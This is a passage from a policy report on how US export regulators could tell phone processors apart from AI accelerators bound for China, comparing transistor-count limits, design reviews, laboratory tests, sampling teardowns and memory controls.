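| 30 billion | 5,940 | 7,790 |

With the association's limit of 10 billion, a designer could in principle build an accelerator with a higher TPP than the H20's 2,368. A limit of 6 billion for the finished package would keep the TPP below the lowest data-center threshold of 1,600 at either ratio, so there would be almost nothing worth hiding in a single chip. It would exempt small modems and many Wi-Fi and television chips, provided an approved packaging company confirmed the count. BIS would have to lower the limit as designs improved. A buyer could also still connect many packages on a circuit board, although this is slower and less efficient.

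Phone processors exceed such a limit, since even Apple's A16 from 2022 has nearly 16 billion transistors. Regulators can therefore use a transistor count to exempt many communications chips, but to exempt phone processors they need evidence of what the transistors do.

### Other ways to check a chip

BIS could make such evidence a condition of a license, or accept it as a new way to overcome the presumption. Several methods are available, and they test for different things.

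| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential design review | The highest TPP the design allows | The real buyer | Before production |
| Independent laboratory test | The performance of a finished sample | Circuits that somebody has switched off | Before shipment |
| Sampling and teardown | What a package contains | Packages that the inspector never sees | Before or after shipment |
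| Matching chips to phones sold | Whether dies have gone missing | Diversion before the launch | Months after shipment |
| Controls on HBM and packaging | Whether a leading type of accelerator is possible | Accelerators with ordinary memory | Before packaging |

A design reviewer can calculate a chip's TPP from its layout by counting the units that multiply and add. Suppose the AI unit of a phone processor has 16,384 of them for 8-bit numbers, each completing 1.2 billion steps a second. Together they complete 19.7 trillion steps a second, so the TPP is 2 × 19.7 × 8, or about 315. The designer could understate the clock speed, so the reviewer can assume a high one. At 3 billion steps a second, the TPP would still be only about 790.

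The foundry makes its masks from the same file, so it can confirm that the design it prints is the one the reviewer saw. The main obstacle is confidentiality. Chinese companies might accept review by a neutral laboratory with no chip business more readily than review by TSMC's engineers or the US government.

According to The Straits Times, TSMC already did something similar for certain Chinese designs but can no longer rely on this process for affected customers. BIS has therefore removed a check that came closer to measuring AI performance than a transistor count does.

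BIS already uses laboratory tests for a much more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, an AI accelerator with the same TPP as the H100. Since January 15, 2026, it has been willing to consider sales of the H200 to China if the exporter meets several conditions, according to the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must verify the chip's performance. Exporters must also certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. Shipments to China and Macau can be no more than half the quantity that goes to customers for use in the United States.

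The H200 has about 50 times the TPP of the typical phone chip in the earlier comparison. If a laboratory can check the specifications of an H200, it can also check those of a phone processor. It would need to test only a sample, because all chips from one set of masks have the same circuits. A laboratory in Taiwan could test chips from the first batch while TSMC held the rest, so the chips would not have to pass through the United States.

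However, a test shows only what the chip does in its current configuration. Nvidia disabled circuits to make the H20, and a dishonest designer could do so in a way that it could later reverse. The chip would then pass the test, and the designer could make it faster after delivery. To rule this out, the laboratory would need the layout as well as the chip.

**Sampling and teardown.** The teardown that exposed the Sophgo order came too late to stop the deliveries. BIS could require random checks at the packaging company before the chips leave. If a share *f* of the packages breaks the rules, the chance that a sample of *n* packages contains at least one of them is:

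**Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If one package in 100 is bad, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, but if one in 1,000 is bad, the chance falls to 26%. The formula assumes that the inspector can choose from all the packages. A dishonest packaging company could report some dies as defective and use them elsewhere, so the inspector also has to compare the dies the company received with the packages it finished and the scrap it kept.

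The foundry knows from its own records which set of masks produced each wafer, which makes a teardown more informative. If TSMC buys a Xiaomi phone, opens it and matches the die to a set of masks, it knows that every other die from those masks has the same design. Dies missing from the count would then matter much less, because they would be ordinary phone processors with few of the fast links that an AI cluster needs.

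Without that match, a small discrepancy could be serious. Suppose a designer ordered 10 million "phone" dies and only 9.5 million phones appeared. If the missing 500,000 were the small AI dies from the earlier example, they would have as much arithmetic performance as 50,000 H100s.

BIS could therefore license phone chips in stages. After a design review, it could let the foundry ship enough chips for the phone's launch, then ship the rest once inspectors had found the die in phones on sale. If the inspectors opened Huawei's phones too, they could also find a Huawei chip that had been ordered under another company's name.

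Few companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the large interposers that connect it to a processor, so regulators have fewer suppliers to watch. Phone processors use neither, so strict controls on both would hardly affect phone makers, but they would slow Huawei's production of the Ascend 910C, which depends on scarce HBM.

But designers are finding alternatives to HBM, as with Xiaomi's O100 and probably one version of Huawei's Ascend 950. Controls on HBM and packaging can keep China short of one important type of accelerator, but BIS would still need a design review or a test to identify the other types.
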